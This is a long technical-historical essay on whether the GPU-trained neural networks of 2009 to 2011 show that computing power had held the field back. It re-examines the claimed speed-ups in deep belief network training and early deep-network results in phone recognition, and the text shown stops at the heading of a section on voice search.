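# GPU-trained neural networks of 2009 to 2011 as evidence that computing power had held the field back

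## What was in dispute, and what would count as evidence

Between 2009 and 2011, several research groups trained artificial neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples, on graphics processing units (GPUs). These chips were designed to draw images for video games and perform thousands of simple operations at once. The groups used them to build larger networks or train networks for longer, and error rates fell in the recognition of handwritten digits, speech and traffic signs. This was before a GPU-trained network won the 2012 ImageNet contest for labelling photographs and neural networks moved to the centre of the field. The main training procedure, however, dated from the 1980s. The results of 2009 to 2011 are therefore used as evidence in the debate about why neural networks took so long to work well, and how far a shortage of computing power had held them back.

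### The networks and their arithmetic

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve that flattens at both ends. In symbols, unit j outputs yⱼ = f(Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ), where xᵢ is the output of unit i below, wⱼᵢ is the weight on the connection between them and f is the curve. In a digit reader, the bottom layer holds the brightness of each pixel and the top layer has ten units, one per digit. The layers in between are called hidden layers. Training means finding good values for the weights.

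Back-propagation is the standard way to train a neural network's weights. The program feeds in a labelled example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and works backwards to compute how each weight should change. The error signal at a unit is the weighted sum of the signals at the units above it, multiplied by the slope of the unit's curve. The program then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams reported in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986) that hidden units trained this way come to represent important features of the task. A program can change the weights after every example (online training) or after a group of examples (mini-batch training). One pass through the training set is an epoch.

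In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the simplest design, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, so the number of weights grows quickly. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so a first hidden layer of 1,000 units already needs 784,000 weights. An MLP also ignores the layout of the image. In 2003 Simard, Steinkraus and Platt pointed out in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* that scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way and retraining the MLP would give identical results.

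A convolutional network uses the layout of an image. It applies the same small filters across the whole image, and later layers combine what the filters detect at a coarser resolution. The first layer of Simard and colleagues' network had five filters of 5 by 5 pixels, for a total of 125 filter weights. Fewer weights are easier to estimate from a given number of examples, so this design can lower the error rate for reasons unrelated to hardware speed.

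A deep belief network (DBN) gets its weights in two stages. During pre-training, the layers learn one at a time from unlabelled data, each taking the outputs of the layer below as its input. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) give the rule for updating one weight in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* as wᵢⱼ := wᵢⱼ + η(⟨xᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨xᵢhⱼ⟩sample). The brackets measure how often input i and hidden unit j are active together, first on real data and then when the layer generates its own input, and η is a small step size. In the second stage, back-propagation on labelled examples adjusts the weights in every layer. Bengio and LeCun (2007) observe in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* that the finished network differs from an ordinary MLP only in its initial weights.

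Most of the work in all of these networks is matrix multiplication. A layer's weights form one matrix, or table of numbers, a batch of inputs forms another, and their product gives the sums the layer needs. No entry in the product depends on any other, so many slow cores can compute the entries in parallel. An ordinary processor (CPU) has a few fast cores and devotes much of its circuitry to caching and control, whereas the GeForce GTX 280, a card that two of the groups used, had 240 simple cores. However, moving data to and from the card is slow. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices on their card, the job took about 20 milliseconds, and the calculation itself took only 0.5% of that time. Transfers took the rest, so the weights have to stay on the card throughout training.

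Programming was also an obstacle. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) recount in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* that, until 2007, programmers had to recast general calculations as graphical operations to run them on a GPU. Researchers had done this for an MLP and a convolutional network by 2005, with modest gains in speed. In 2007 the chip maker NVIDIA released CUDA, a general programming language for its cards, which probably helps explain why the results cluster from 2009 onwards.

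### Where neural networks stood around 2008

Neural networks were very popular in the early 1990s but later went out of fashion. Simard and colleagues recall that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, noted that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. According to Bengio and LeCun, the most popular approach to a new problem was to design a clever representation of the data by hand and give it to a standard learner such as a support vector machine (SVM). An SVM compares a new input with stored training examples and takes a weighted vote. Its training problem is convex, which guarantees that a search cannot get stuck in a poor solution, and neural networks lack this guarantee. LeCun (2007) complained in a December talk, *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, that his colleagues valued convexity too highly. He listed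 error rates on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, and they favoured SVMs less than the method's popularity would suggest. Without any built-in knowledge of images, an SVM misread 1.40% of the test digits, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) 1.53% and a pre-trained deep network 0.95%. Convolutional networks had reached about 0.4% with the help of distorted training images.

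Networks with many hidden layers had a worse reputation. Bengio and LeCun write that, until very recently, studies had often found them no better than networks with one or two hidden layers, and frequently worse. Part of the usual explanation was the vanishing gradient. In *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* (1998), Hochreiter calculated the effect for recurrent networks. These feed their outputs back into themselves, so each step in time acts like one more layer. Along any single path, the error signal is multiplied at each step by a weight times a slope. The logistic function, a common choice for the curve f, has a slope of at most 0.25, so this factor stays below 1 unless the weight exceeds 4. With weights of 1, the signal on a path shrinks at least fourfold per step, and after eight steps at most 1/65,536 of it remains. Larger weights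 do not help much, because they push units onto the flat ends of the curve. A higher learning rate does not help either, because it magnifies the changes near the output just as much as those far from it.

It is unclear what this implies about computing power. A weak signal still changes the weights, and Hochreiter describes the damage as excessive learning time. Cireşan and colleagues asked in 2010 whether deep MLPs really fail or "just need more training time." Hochreiter's experiments suggest that more time might not help. One standard gradient method never learned to carry a symbol across ten time steps in 5 million training sequences, and another failed at 100 steps. A redesigned network, the Long Short-Term Memory, managed 100 steps after about 5,000 sequences. Ten steps is comparable to the depth of the networks at issue, but a recurrent network reuses the same weights at every step,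 so the result applies to them only loosely.

LeCun was more hopeful because he thought gradient descent was unreliable mainly when a network was barely big enough for its task. He advised making the network much larger than necessary and constraining it in other ways, and he reported that large networks gave very consistent results. If he was right, extra computation would make networks easier to train as well as let them represent more.

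### Three claims and the case against them

People who credit computing power for the later results can mean rather different things:

- **Scaling claim:** the same method gives better results when it is given more computation.
- **Bottleneck claim:** lack of computation held results back more than lack of data or ideas did.
- **Sufficiency claim:** the methods known by the early 1990s needed only more computation to succeed.

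For any given task, the sufficiency claim implies the bottleneck claim, which in turn implies the scaling claim. Evidence that more computation helped would not settle the first two claims, but evidence that it made no difference would refute all three for that task.

Of the claims in dispute, the bottleneck claim is closest to what researchers wrote at the time. Raina and colleagues called the difficulty of learning large models "a severe limitation" and thought that more parameters or more training data might bring very significant gains. They cited language processing, where simple models had beaten complex ones because researchers could train the simple ones on far more text. Computation mattered there because it let researchers use more data, so the example does not separate computation from data as clearly as the bottleneck claim does. Cireşan and colleagues wrote that hardware progress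 "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", but added that the future would belong to a combination of the two. Neither statement goes as far as the sufficiency claim.

The opposing view is that the networks were limited in principle. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, gave it a statistical form. Imagine training the same kind of network on many different samples of data. Its expected squared error, measured against the best possible prediction, is the sum of two parts:

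expected error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the best prediction and the average answer of networks trained on different samples. Variance is how much those networks' answers differ from one another. A flexible network has low bias and high variance, and reducing the variance takes either more examples or assumptions that the designer builds in. "Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma" (1992) argued that hard problems of perception would require a prohibitive number of examples, and that fast hardware would not help.

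Geman and colleagues supported their argument with an experiment. They trained a network with only four hidden units on 200 digits at a time, after flipping a fifth of the pixels at random. The error on new digits was lowest after about 100 epochs and then rose, while the fit to the training digits kept improving, so more computation made the overfitting worse. But 200 examples is only a three-hundredth of MNIST's training set, and an argument based on a shortage of examples weakens as more become available. Geman and colleagues also recommended constrained designs and cited early work on convolutional networks among the successes. Strong results from convolutional networks would therefore fit their position, while strong results from a plain MLP would be harder to reconcile with it.

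The rival views predict different results from enlarging a network or training it for longer. Measuring error on the training examples as well as the test examples helps distinguish between them.

| Outcome | Training error | Test error | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gains | Falls | Falls | The scaling claim holds over that range |
| Plateau | Flat, or already near zero | Flat | Data or design is the limit |
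| Overfitting | Falls | Rises | Too few examples for so flexible a network |
| Failure to train | Stays high | Stays high | The training method cannot use the extra layers or time |

If the bottleneck claim is true, more computing power should bring steady gains, larger than those that better data or a better design would have brought on the old hardware. For the sufficiency claim to be true, the gains must continue until the method works, with no ingredient newer than the early 1990s.

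Some evidence of plateaus predates the GPU results. Simard and colleagues got no lower error when they used more than five filter types in the first layer of their convolutional network, or 100 instead of 50 in the second. One convolutional network in LeCun's talk misread 0.70% of the MNIST test digits but 0.01% of the training digits. It had almost no mistakes left to correct through further passes over the same training images, though a larger network might still have generalised better.

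### Why a record does not settle the matter

A new record shows that a network, a training set, a training method and a machine worked well together, but not how much each contributed. For example, experiments in the mid-1990s with a one-hidden-layer MLP on MNIST gave an error rate of 1.6%, using simple distortions of the training images such as shifts and rotations. In 2003 Simard and colleagues got 1.1% with similar distortions and a slightly smaller network. They offered two possible explanations. Hardware had become 1.5 orders of magnitude (roughly thirty times) faster, so they could train for hundreds of epochs, and they had also switched to an error function that trained faster. They did not separate the two, so those figures don't show how much of the gain came from the hardware. The effect of the training data is much clearer, because they varied it while keeping the same network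 and error function. Adding elastic distortions, which imitate the wobble of a writer's hand, cut their error from 1.6% to 0.7%.

The same kind of comparison would test the scaling claim, by changing only the amount of computation and measuring the effect on test error. Testing the bottleneck claim also requires the reverse comparison, with computation fixed and the data or the design changed. Testing the sufficiency claim requires keeping the fast hardware, removing every ingredient that researchers added after the early 1990s, and checking whether the result still holds.

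In practice it is hard to keep everything else fixed, because extra computation has to be used for something. Researchers can use it to train a larger network, to train for more epochs, or to train a committee, meaning several separate networks whose outputs they average. They can also use it to generate deformations, small random distortions of a training image that each yield a new example with the same label. The computer does the work of generating deformations, but the result is more data, and the choice of distortion relies on human knowledge about handwriting. People who attribute the resulting gain to computation will therefore reach a different verdict from those who attribute it to data, even if they agree on every number.

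### The results in order of date

| Date | Task | Network | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Learning features from unlabelled photographs (Raina and colleagues) | DBN with about 100 million weights | One GTX 280 |
| 2009–2011 | Speech recognition | Deep networks with pre-training | GPUs |
| March 2010 | Handwritten digits, MNIST (Cireşan and colleagues) | MLPs with up to 12 million weights | One GTX 280 |
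| 2011 | Digits, toys and small photographs | Convolutional networks | GPUs |
| 2011 | Contests in traffic signs and handwriting | Convolutional networks | GPUs |
| 2012 | ImageNet photographs | Convolutional network | GPUs |

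## Deep belief networks with 100 million weights, and how much faster GPUs were

At a machine-learning conference in Montreal in 2009, Raina and colleagues from Stanford University presented the earliest of these results, a way to pre-train deep belief networks (DBNs) on a single graphics card. They reported that it ran up to 70 times faster than the same training on a dual-core CPU, and that a four-layer network with 100 million weights took about a day instead of several weeks. Their timings are detailed enough to check, and they show that much of the 70-fold speedup came from how slowly the CPU program ran.

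### What the program has to compute

Each layer of a DBN, taken on its own, is a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM). An RBM has visible units x, which hold the input, and hidden units h, which come to represent patterns in it. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, but no unit connects to another in its own layer, which is the restriction in the name. The weights assign a probability to every joint setting of the units:

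P(x, h) ∝ exp(Σᵢⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼhⱼ + Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ)

Here c and b are biases, adjustable numbers that make a unit more or less likely to switch on regardless of the other units. Because of the restriction, the hidden units are independent of one another once the visible units are known, and the reverse also holds:

P(hⱼ = 1 | x) = σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ)

P(xᵢ = 1 | h) = σ(cᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼhⱼ)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. A program can apply it to every unit in a layer at once, which suits a chip with many cores.

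Training should make the real examples more probable. The exact rule needs averages over everything the model might generate, which take far too long to compute, so contrastive divergence approximates them. The program sets the visible units to a real example, draws the hidden units at random from the first formula, draws a reconstruction of the input from the second, and then computes the hidden units again. It changes each weight in proportion to the difference between two averages of the product of x and h, one from the real data and one from the reconstructions. The biases follow the same rule, with x or h alone in place of the product.

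Training takes about ten operations per weight per example, ignoring the random draws and the biases, which add little computation in a large network. The program passes through the weights three times (up, down and up again), and each pass takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. Each of the two averages in the update also takes one multiplication and one addition per weight.

### Fitting the training onto a graphics card

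Raina and colleagues spread learning over several processors by dividing the work within each update. The usual method gives each processor a share of the examples and adds up the results, but they argued that this suits DBNs badly because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced.

Their card, the GTX 280, has 30 multiprocessors with eight cores each. The cores of one multiprocessor share 16 kilobytes of very fast memory, and all 240 cores share one gigabyte of slower main memory. To match this hardware, CUDA divides work into threads, which each do one small piece, and blocks, which are groups of threads that run on the same multiprocessor and can exchange results through its fast memory. The layout of the data affects speed because the card combines requests when neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses, which lets it read its main memory several times faster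 than a CPU reads its own.

The training procedure goes as follows:

1. Copy the starting weights and biases of all layers into the card's main memory, where they stay until training ends.
2. Copy a large block of unlabelled examples to the card.
3. Take a small batch of those examples (192 in the experiments) and compute the update. A library of matrix routines handles the products. For the random draws, each block of threads handles one example and each thread one unit.
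4. Repeat step 3, fetch more examples when needed, and copy the finished weights back at the end.

Raina and colleagues had a sound reason for keeping the weights on the card, but the matrix timing they gave to support it cannot be right. If the calculation took only 0.5% of the 20 milliseconds, the card did two billion operations in 0.1 milliseconds, or 20 trillion a second, which is more than twenty times its peak rate. At the speeds other researchers measured on the same card, the calculation takes about 5.5 milliseconds, roughly a quarter of the total, so transfers would still have taken most of the time.

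### Where the 100 million weights came from

Raina and colleagues compared their network with four published DBNs. The smallest had 1.6 million weights and modelled images of digits. Two that modelled text had 2.6 and 3 million, and the largest, which modelled faces, had 3.8 million. The new network was therefore 26 to 63 times as large. Raina and colleagues called the comparison rough, since the methods differed and the earlier researchers had not necessarily built the largest networks they could.

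The card's speed was only one reason for the increase. Raina and colleagues also used "overlapping patches", because fully connected layers need too many weights for large images on any hardware. In one version, square patches of 24 by 24 pixels, starting eight pixels apart, cover an input image of 144 by 144 pixels. Each patch connects only to its own group of 192 hidden units, so the 256 patches give 49,152 hidden units and 28 million weights. Connecting every pixel to every hidden unit would have taken about a billion weights, or four gigabytes at four bytes each, and the card had one gigabyte. The four-layer network stacked layers connected by patches in this way, with 25,600 inputs, hidden layers of 82,944, 8,192, 4,608 and 1,024 units, and 96 million weights in all.

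The patches resemble the filters of a convolutional network, except that each has its own weights. Raina and colleagues noted that the patches could share weights, which would give a convolutional RBM if they were one pixel apart. Sharing one set across all the patches in the 28-million-weight version would have reduced the number of weights to about 110,000, with the same number of units and nearly the same amount of arithmetic. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how much more a network can do than an earlier one of a different design.

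### The timings

For the speed tests, Raina and colleagues cut random square patches from a large collection of nature photographs and measured the time to process one million of them. The CPU program used Goto BLAS, the faster of two highly optimised matrix libraries they tried, and ran on both cores of a 3.16 GHz chip. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their times, counting ten operations per weight per example. The last two rows are for networks with overlapping patches.

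| Visible × hidden units | Weights (millions) | CPU time (s) | GPU time (s) | Speed-up | CPU rate (billion operations/s) | GPU rate (billion operations/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 0.6 | 497 | 38.6 | 12.9 | 11.9 | 153 |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 | 2,987 | 184 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 228 |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 37 | 93,586 | 1,376 | 68.0 | 3.9 | 268 |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 45 | 125,381 | 1,726 | 72.6 | 3.6 | 261 |
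| 20,736 × 49,152 (patches) | 28 | 32,236 | 3,415 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 83 |
| 36,864 × 92,928 (patches) | 54 | 65,235 | 6,435 | 10.1 | 8.2 | 83 |

Training the largest fully connected network on a million examples took 29 minutes on the GPU and almost 35 hours on the CPU. Raina and colleagues wanted to use tens of millions of examples, which would have taken weeks on the CPU.

The networks with patches gained much less. Raina and colleagues explained that these involve many small matrices, one per patch, which a GPU handles less efficiently. The rates in the table are consistent with this, as the GPU fell to about a third of its best speed. The headline claim about the four-layer network is therefore slightly puzzling, because with a tenfold speed-up, one day of GPU training would replace ten days, not several weeks. The upper layers may have gained more than the patch layers, but the paper has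 no separate timings for them.

The same paper also covers sparse coding, a method that describes each input as a combination of a few patterns from a learned collection. The GPU was 5 to 15 times faster than the CPU at this task, but Raina and colleagues ran a new algorithm designed for the GPU against an older one on the CPU, so the speed-up reflects the algorithm as well as the hardware. It also depended on how many of the 1,024 patterns were active for each input, rising from 5.2 when about 3% were active to 15.3 at 10%. The CPU's time more than quadrupled between those two settings, while the GPU's rose by half.

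### Taking apart the factor of 72.6

Between the network with 4.2 million weights and the one with 45 million, the speed-up grew 4.5-fold, from 16.2 to 72.6, almost entirely because the CPU slowed down. The CPU's rate fell nearly fourfold, from 14 billion operations a second to 3.6 billion, while the GPU's rose by only 15%. Raina and colleagues attributed the high speed-ups to the GPU, which can divide large matrices among more blocks and so hide the delays of reading memory, but that effect is small here. If the CPU had kept up its best rate on the larger network, it would have finished a million examples in about nine hours, and the speed-up would have been close to 19.

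It is less clear why the CPU slowed down. Raina and colleagues did not name the chip, but its speed and number of cores match Intel's Core 2 Duo E8500, which has a six-megabyte cache (fast memory on the chip itself) according to SPEC (2008), which publishes processor benchmarks. Outgrowing the cache does not seem to explain the slowdown, because the network with 4.2 million weights needs 17 megabytes and still ran fastest of all. A good matrix routine can handle weights that don't fit in the cache by loading part of them and using that part for the whole batch before it loads the next.

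The speed of main memory does not seem to have been the limit either. The CPU took 24 seconds to process one batch on the largest network, in which time the memory connection that SPEC lists could in principle have delivered the full set of weights more than a thousand times. The program probably used memory inefficiently. The patch networks fit this explanation, since each patch's weight matrix is smaller than half a megabyte, and the CPU sustained more than 8 billion operations a second on them even with 54 million weights in total.

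The chips' peak rates lead to the same conclusion. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, give the GTX 280 a peak of 311 billion operations a second, or 933 billion for programs that can keep all of its arithmetic units busy. Their CPU, a newer four-core Core i7-960, had a peak of 102 billion, or eight operations per core per clock tick. If the older dual-core chip also did eight per core per tick, its peak was about 51 billion, and the GPU's was 6 to 18 times higher. The GPU's memory was about 13 times faster, so both ratios are far below the 72.6-fold speedup.

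The GPU figures are consistent with other measurements. Lee and colleagues measured 364 billion operations a second for matrix multiplication on the same card, and Li, Dongarra and Tomov (2009), in *A Note on Auto-tuning GEMM for GPUs*, put the best known rate at 375 billion. The DBN training reached about 70% of that, which is plausible for a program that also has to draw random numbers and suggests that the count of ten operations is about right. So on the largest network, a well-tuned GPU program was compared with a CPU program running at 7% of its chip's peak.

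### How common such ratios were

Lee and colleagues set out to explain why so many papers reported that GPUs were 10 to 1,000 times faster than CPUs. They tuned 14 basic calculations for both a GPU, the GTX 280, and a CPU, the Core i7, and found that the GPU was 2.5 times faster on average. Only one calculation ran more than ten times faster on the GPU, and two ran faster on the CPU. They attributed the earlier ratios to weak CPUs and, above all, to unoptimised CPU code. One earlier paper had reported a speed-up of 114 times for a fluid simulation, which fell to 5 times when Lee and colleagues used all the CPU's cores and rearranged the data in memory.

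Lee and colleagues worked for Intel, which sells CPUs, so they had a reason to look for a small gap. They also used a newer CPU than Raina and colleagues did, with twice as many cores. But they left out the time needed to move data to and from the card, which favours the GPU. The GPU was 3.9 times faster at matrix multiplication, the most relevant of their tests to neural networks.

The Core i7 reached 92% of its peak on matrix multiplication. If careful tuning had brought Raina and colleagues' dual-core CPU to the same percentage of its peak, it would have managed about 46 billion operations a second, and the GPU's speed-up on the largest network would have dropped to roughly 5 to 6 times. Training involves more than matrix multiplication, so this estimate probably overstates the CPU's speed. A fair speed-up figure for those two chips likely lies between 6 and 19 times.

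The paper contains a second case like this, for image filtering, the main operation in a convolutional network. Raina and colleagues reported a speed-up of more than 100 over both a C program and a Matlab program, while Lee and colleagues found a speed-up of 2.8 for filtering on the same card. The filters and CPUs differed, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold. Raina and colleagues' main result, the speed-up for the DBN, also changed from up to 55 in a version of the abstract in a conference archive to 70 in the final paper.

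Raina and colleagues included data transfers in their timings, which avoids a common criticism of GPU comparisons. Gregg and Hazelwood showed in *Where is the Data?* (2011) that many published ratios left transfers out, and that a calculation could take 2 to 50 times longer with them included. Transfers mattered little here because the weights stayed on the card and only the examples had to move. A million inputs of 4,096 pixels come to about 16 gigabytes, which would take around ten seconds of the 29-minute total to move at the speeds Gregg and Hazelwood measured on similar machines.

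A researcher in 2009 who had that machine and a good matrix library would have waited 35 hours instead of 29 minutes, so the 72.6-fold speed-up is real. As evidence about hardware, though, the ratio is too high by a factor of four or more, and poor software was part of the obstacle that the GPU removed. Other speed-ups from the period, such as the 40-fold one that Cireşan and colleagues reported for their digit network, need to be checked in the same way for how fast the CPU was actually running.

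### Networks on graphics cards before CUDA

The importance of the CPU program was already visible in 2005, when Steinkraus, Buck and Simard used graphics cards to train a network with one hidden layer on the MNIST digits (*Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*). Steinkraus and Simard worked at Microsoft, where training a handwriting recogniser took weeks, and the paper calls training time "a major bottleneck". This is some of the most direct testimony from before 2009 that computing power held the field back, although it comes from people building a product and concerns how quickly they could improve it.

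Steinkraus and colleagues' method already had the main features of the later one, with the weights kept on the card and examples arriving in groups of 1,000. But the programming was much more awkward. Graphics cards then ran small programs called pixel shaders, each of which computed the colour of one point in a triangle. To multiply two vectors, the researchers had to present them as surface textures and "draw" the result. A shader could not read its neighbours' results, so adding up a row of numbers took several rounds of drawing. One training step needed about twenty different shaders.

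With 1,000 hidden units, the network trained 3.3 times faster on an NVIDIA card than with the group's basic CPU program. But Intel's tuned matrix library made the CPU program 2.2 times faster, which left the card only about 1.5 times faster. With 200 hidden units, the tuned CPU program was faster than the card. Steinkraus and colleagues found that the basic program was slow because back-propagation needs the weight matrix in transposed form, and so reads memory in an order that the cache handles poorly. Something similar could have slowed down the Stanford CPU program, but that is a guess.

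A rival card from ATI ran training seven times faster than the basic CPU program but was useless for it, because the card stored numbers with 24 bits instead of 32. Training makes a great many tiny changes to the weights, and these were lost in the rounding. The trained network made about twice as many errors. 24 bits were enough to run a network that had already been trained.

A year later, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006), rearranged the filtering step of convolutional networks into an ordinary matrix product. Training became 2.4 to 3.0 times faster with a tuned CPU library and 3.1 to 4.1 times faster on a GPU, so most of the gain was available without a graphics card.

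By the same kind of count, the NVIDIA card of 2005 performed about 1.4 billion operations a second on the network with 1,000 hidden units. Four years later, the GTX 280 performed 153 billion on the smallest of the Stanford networks, which had slightly fewer weights. Better chips explain only part of this hundredfold increase.

CUDA also helped. Its threads could share memory and wait for one another, so a sum no longer took several rendering passes, and programmers could call ready-made matrix routines. Those routines were still improving quickly. Volkov and Demmel, in *Benchmarking GPUs to Tune Dense Linear Algebra* (2008), presented a matrix multiplication routine that ran 60% faster than NVIDIA's own on the same cards. Li and colleagues reported that NVIDIA's library was using Volkov and Demmel's design by January 2009, and that reaching such speeds had taken extensive knowledge of GPUs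 and "even backward engineering" of undocumented features.

The third part was a change in the training method. Steinkraus and colleagues used online training, so the card had to fetch every weight again for each example. With mini-batches of 192, a card can fetch each weight once and use it for all 192 examples. Nobody measured the three contributions separately, but two of them were changes in software and method that came in the same few years as the faster chips.

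### Running times without error rates

Raina and colleagues measured only time. They did not report how well the network with 100 million weights recognised anything or reconstructed unseen photographs, and they did not compare it with a smaller network on any task. Their closest evidence that size helps was an earlier finding that sparse coding shows end-stopping only when the model is large. End-stopping also occurs in animals' visual systems, where some cells respond to a short line but not to a longer one. The finding suggests that size can change what a model learns, but not that larger models make fewer mistakes.

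This paper therefore does not test the scaling claim. It would have been simple to pre-train the networks with 4 and 45 million weights on the same photographs, using the same equipment, then train each on a labelled task and compare the errors. Data for pre-training was plentiful because random patches of photographs need no labels, so the shortage of examples that worried Geman and colleagues is less serious here than when learning from labelled images.

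Seconds per million examples are also an incomplete measure of learning speed, because the time to reach a given quality also depends on how many examples the training needs. The CPU and the GPU both used batches of 192, so the ratio between them is fair for that setting, but large batches suit a GPU particularly well. Steinkraus and colleagues preferred online training for handwriting. If a CPU user could have reached the same quality from fewer examples by using smaller batches, the GPU's practical advantage would have been smaller than the table shows.

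The 2009 paper was still influential. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013), Coates, Huval and colleagues, again including Ng, trained networks with a billion weights on three machines with GPUs, whereas an earlier system had needed 1,000 machines with CPUs for networks of that size. They credited the 2009 paper for both its local connections and its use of GPUs, and listed it among the "many empirical successes" that had encouraged researchers to build larger models. The 2009 work had made such models practical to train, and speech recognition experiments soon tested whether they also made fewer errors.

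## Speech recognition with GPU-trained deep networks

Speech recognition was a demanding test for neural networks because the existing method was mature and companies relied on it. Researchers at the University of Toronto and Microsoft replaced one component of the standard recogniser with a deep network trained on GPUs. Their systems made about a sixth fewer errors on spoken search queries and a third fewer on telephone conversations.

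### The standard recogniser and the part that changed

A recogniser cuts a recording into short overlapping slices called frames. Each typically lasts 25 milliseconds and starts 10 milliseconds after the one before, so a second of speech gives 100 frames. The recogniser reduces each frame to a few dozen numbers. These are usually mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which describe the broad shape of the sound's spectrum and leave out the rest.

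A hidden Markov model (HMM) treats speech as a path through a series of hidden states. Each phone, a basic sound such as the "s" in "sun", usually has three states, for its beginning, middle and end. The model has a probability for each move between states, and a search program looks for the path that best explains the frames. To do this it needs to know how probable each frame would be in each state. A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) supplies this as a weighted sum of bell curves:

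p(x | s) = Σₖ cₖ N(x; μₖ, vₖ)

Here x is the frame, s is the state, and the k-th bell curve has mean μₖ, variance vₖ and weight cₖ. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) says that GMMs were so successful that any new method had difficulty beating them.

GMMs are also inefficient when a frame combines independent patterns. If 20 patterns can occur in the low frequencies and, independently, 30 in the high frequencies, a GMM needs 600 bell curves, one for each combination, because it models each frame with a single curve. A network needs only 50 units, because it can have one active for each half of the spectrum. In *Acoustic Modeling using Deep Belief Networks*, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton used this argument to explain why GMM recognisers need so many bell curves, most of them fitted to a tiny share of the data.

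In the new systems, a network takes a window of several frames, often 11, and outputs the probability of each state, P(s | x). The HMM needs p(x | s), which by Bayes' rule is proportional to P(s | x) / P(s), so the recogniser only has to divide the network's output by how common each state is. The rest of the recogniser can stay the same. The old GMM recogniser even supplies the network's training labels, by assigning each frame of a transcribed recording to a state.

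Researchers had used networks with one hidden layer in the same role about twenty years earlier, but the gains were too small to displace GMMs. Hinton and colleagues, who included members of all the main groups, explained that "neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms were adequate" for training many layers on large amounts of data. Their testimony supports the claim that computing power was in short supply, but it also counts against the claim that more computing power would have been enough, since they blamed the algorithms too.

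### Phone recognition on a small dataset

The first results came from *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, a 2009 workshop paper by Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton. They trained networks to identify the sequence of phones in speech, using about three hours of recordings from 462 speakers in TIMIT, a standard collection of read sentences. They measured the phone error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra phones. Their best deep belief network had four hidden layers of 2,048 units and a fifth layer of 128. Its error rate was 23.0%, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier result the paper listed.

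Mohamed and colleagues also varied the width of the hidden layers in a four-layer network. The weight counts below are calculated from the layer sizes.

| Units per hidden layer | Weights (millions) | Phone error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 3.7 | 23.46% |
| 2,048 | 14 | 23.36% |
| 3,072 | 30 | 23.54% |

An eightfold increase in weights made no real difference. Adding layers helped at first, but with four or more layers the error on the test speakers stayed between 23% and 24%. Both plateaus began at sizes well below the largest the hardware could handle.

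The longer journal version has a comparison that separates the effect of depth from that of computation more cleanly. Mohamed and colleagues found that four layers of 512 hidden units were more accurate than one layer of 2,048. With their 11-frame window and 39 numbers per frame, the deep network has about 1.1 million weights and the shallow one 1.25 million, so the deep one took slightly less computation to run and fine-tune. It did need extra pre-training for its upper layers, but since it was no larger, the gain came from arranging the units differently.

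Depth helped only after pre-training. Pre-training made little difference to networks with one hidden layer, which had an error rate of 24.5% with it and 24.4% without. When Mohamed and colleagues started deeper networks from small random weights, the extra layers did not help. They attributed this to increased overfitting, which offset the benefit of the added flexibility and which pre-training reduced. Geman and colleagues had warned of overfitting in 1992, and three hours of speech is little data for a network with millions of weights. A researcher with the same GPU but only the training methods of the early 1990s would probably have seen no gain from additional layers on this task.

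The journal version reduced the error rate to 20.7%, mostly by changing the networks' input. With MFCCs, the error rate had stayed at about 22% or above. Mohamed and colleagues replaced them with the output of 40 frequency filters, a less processed description of the sound that GMMs handle badly because neighbouring filters are strongly correlated. In *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine* (2010), Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues reached 20.5% by changing the design of the first layer instead.

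Mohamed and colleagues believed that MFCCs, GMMs and HMMs had developed together when computers were too slow for anything more demanding. If they were right, slow hardware had affected speech recognition indirectly, by influencing which inputs and models researchers chose. Comparing training times would not reveal this effect.

TIMIT is fairly weak evidence that deep networks were better than the alternatives. The test set has only 24 speakers, and according to the workshop paper, many of the differences between network sizes were not statistically significant. The journal version lists a GMM recogniser with an error rate of 22.7%, already better than the workshop paper's DBN. In *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (2013), Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury described the first results as "only slightly superior" to the best single system of the time.

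### Voice search and a larger set of outputs

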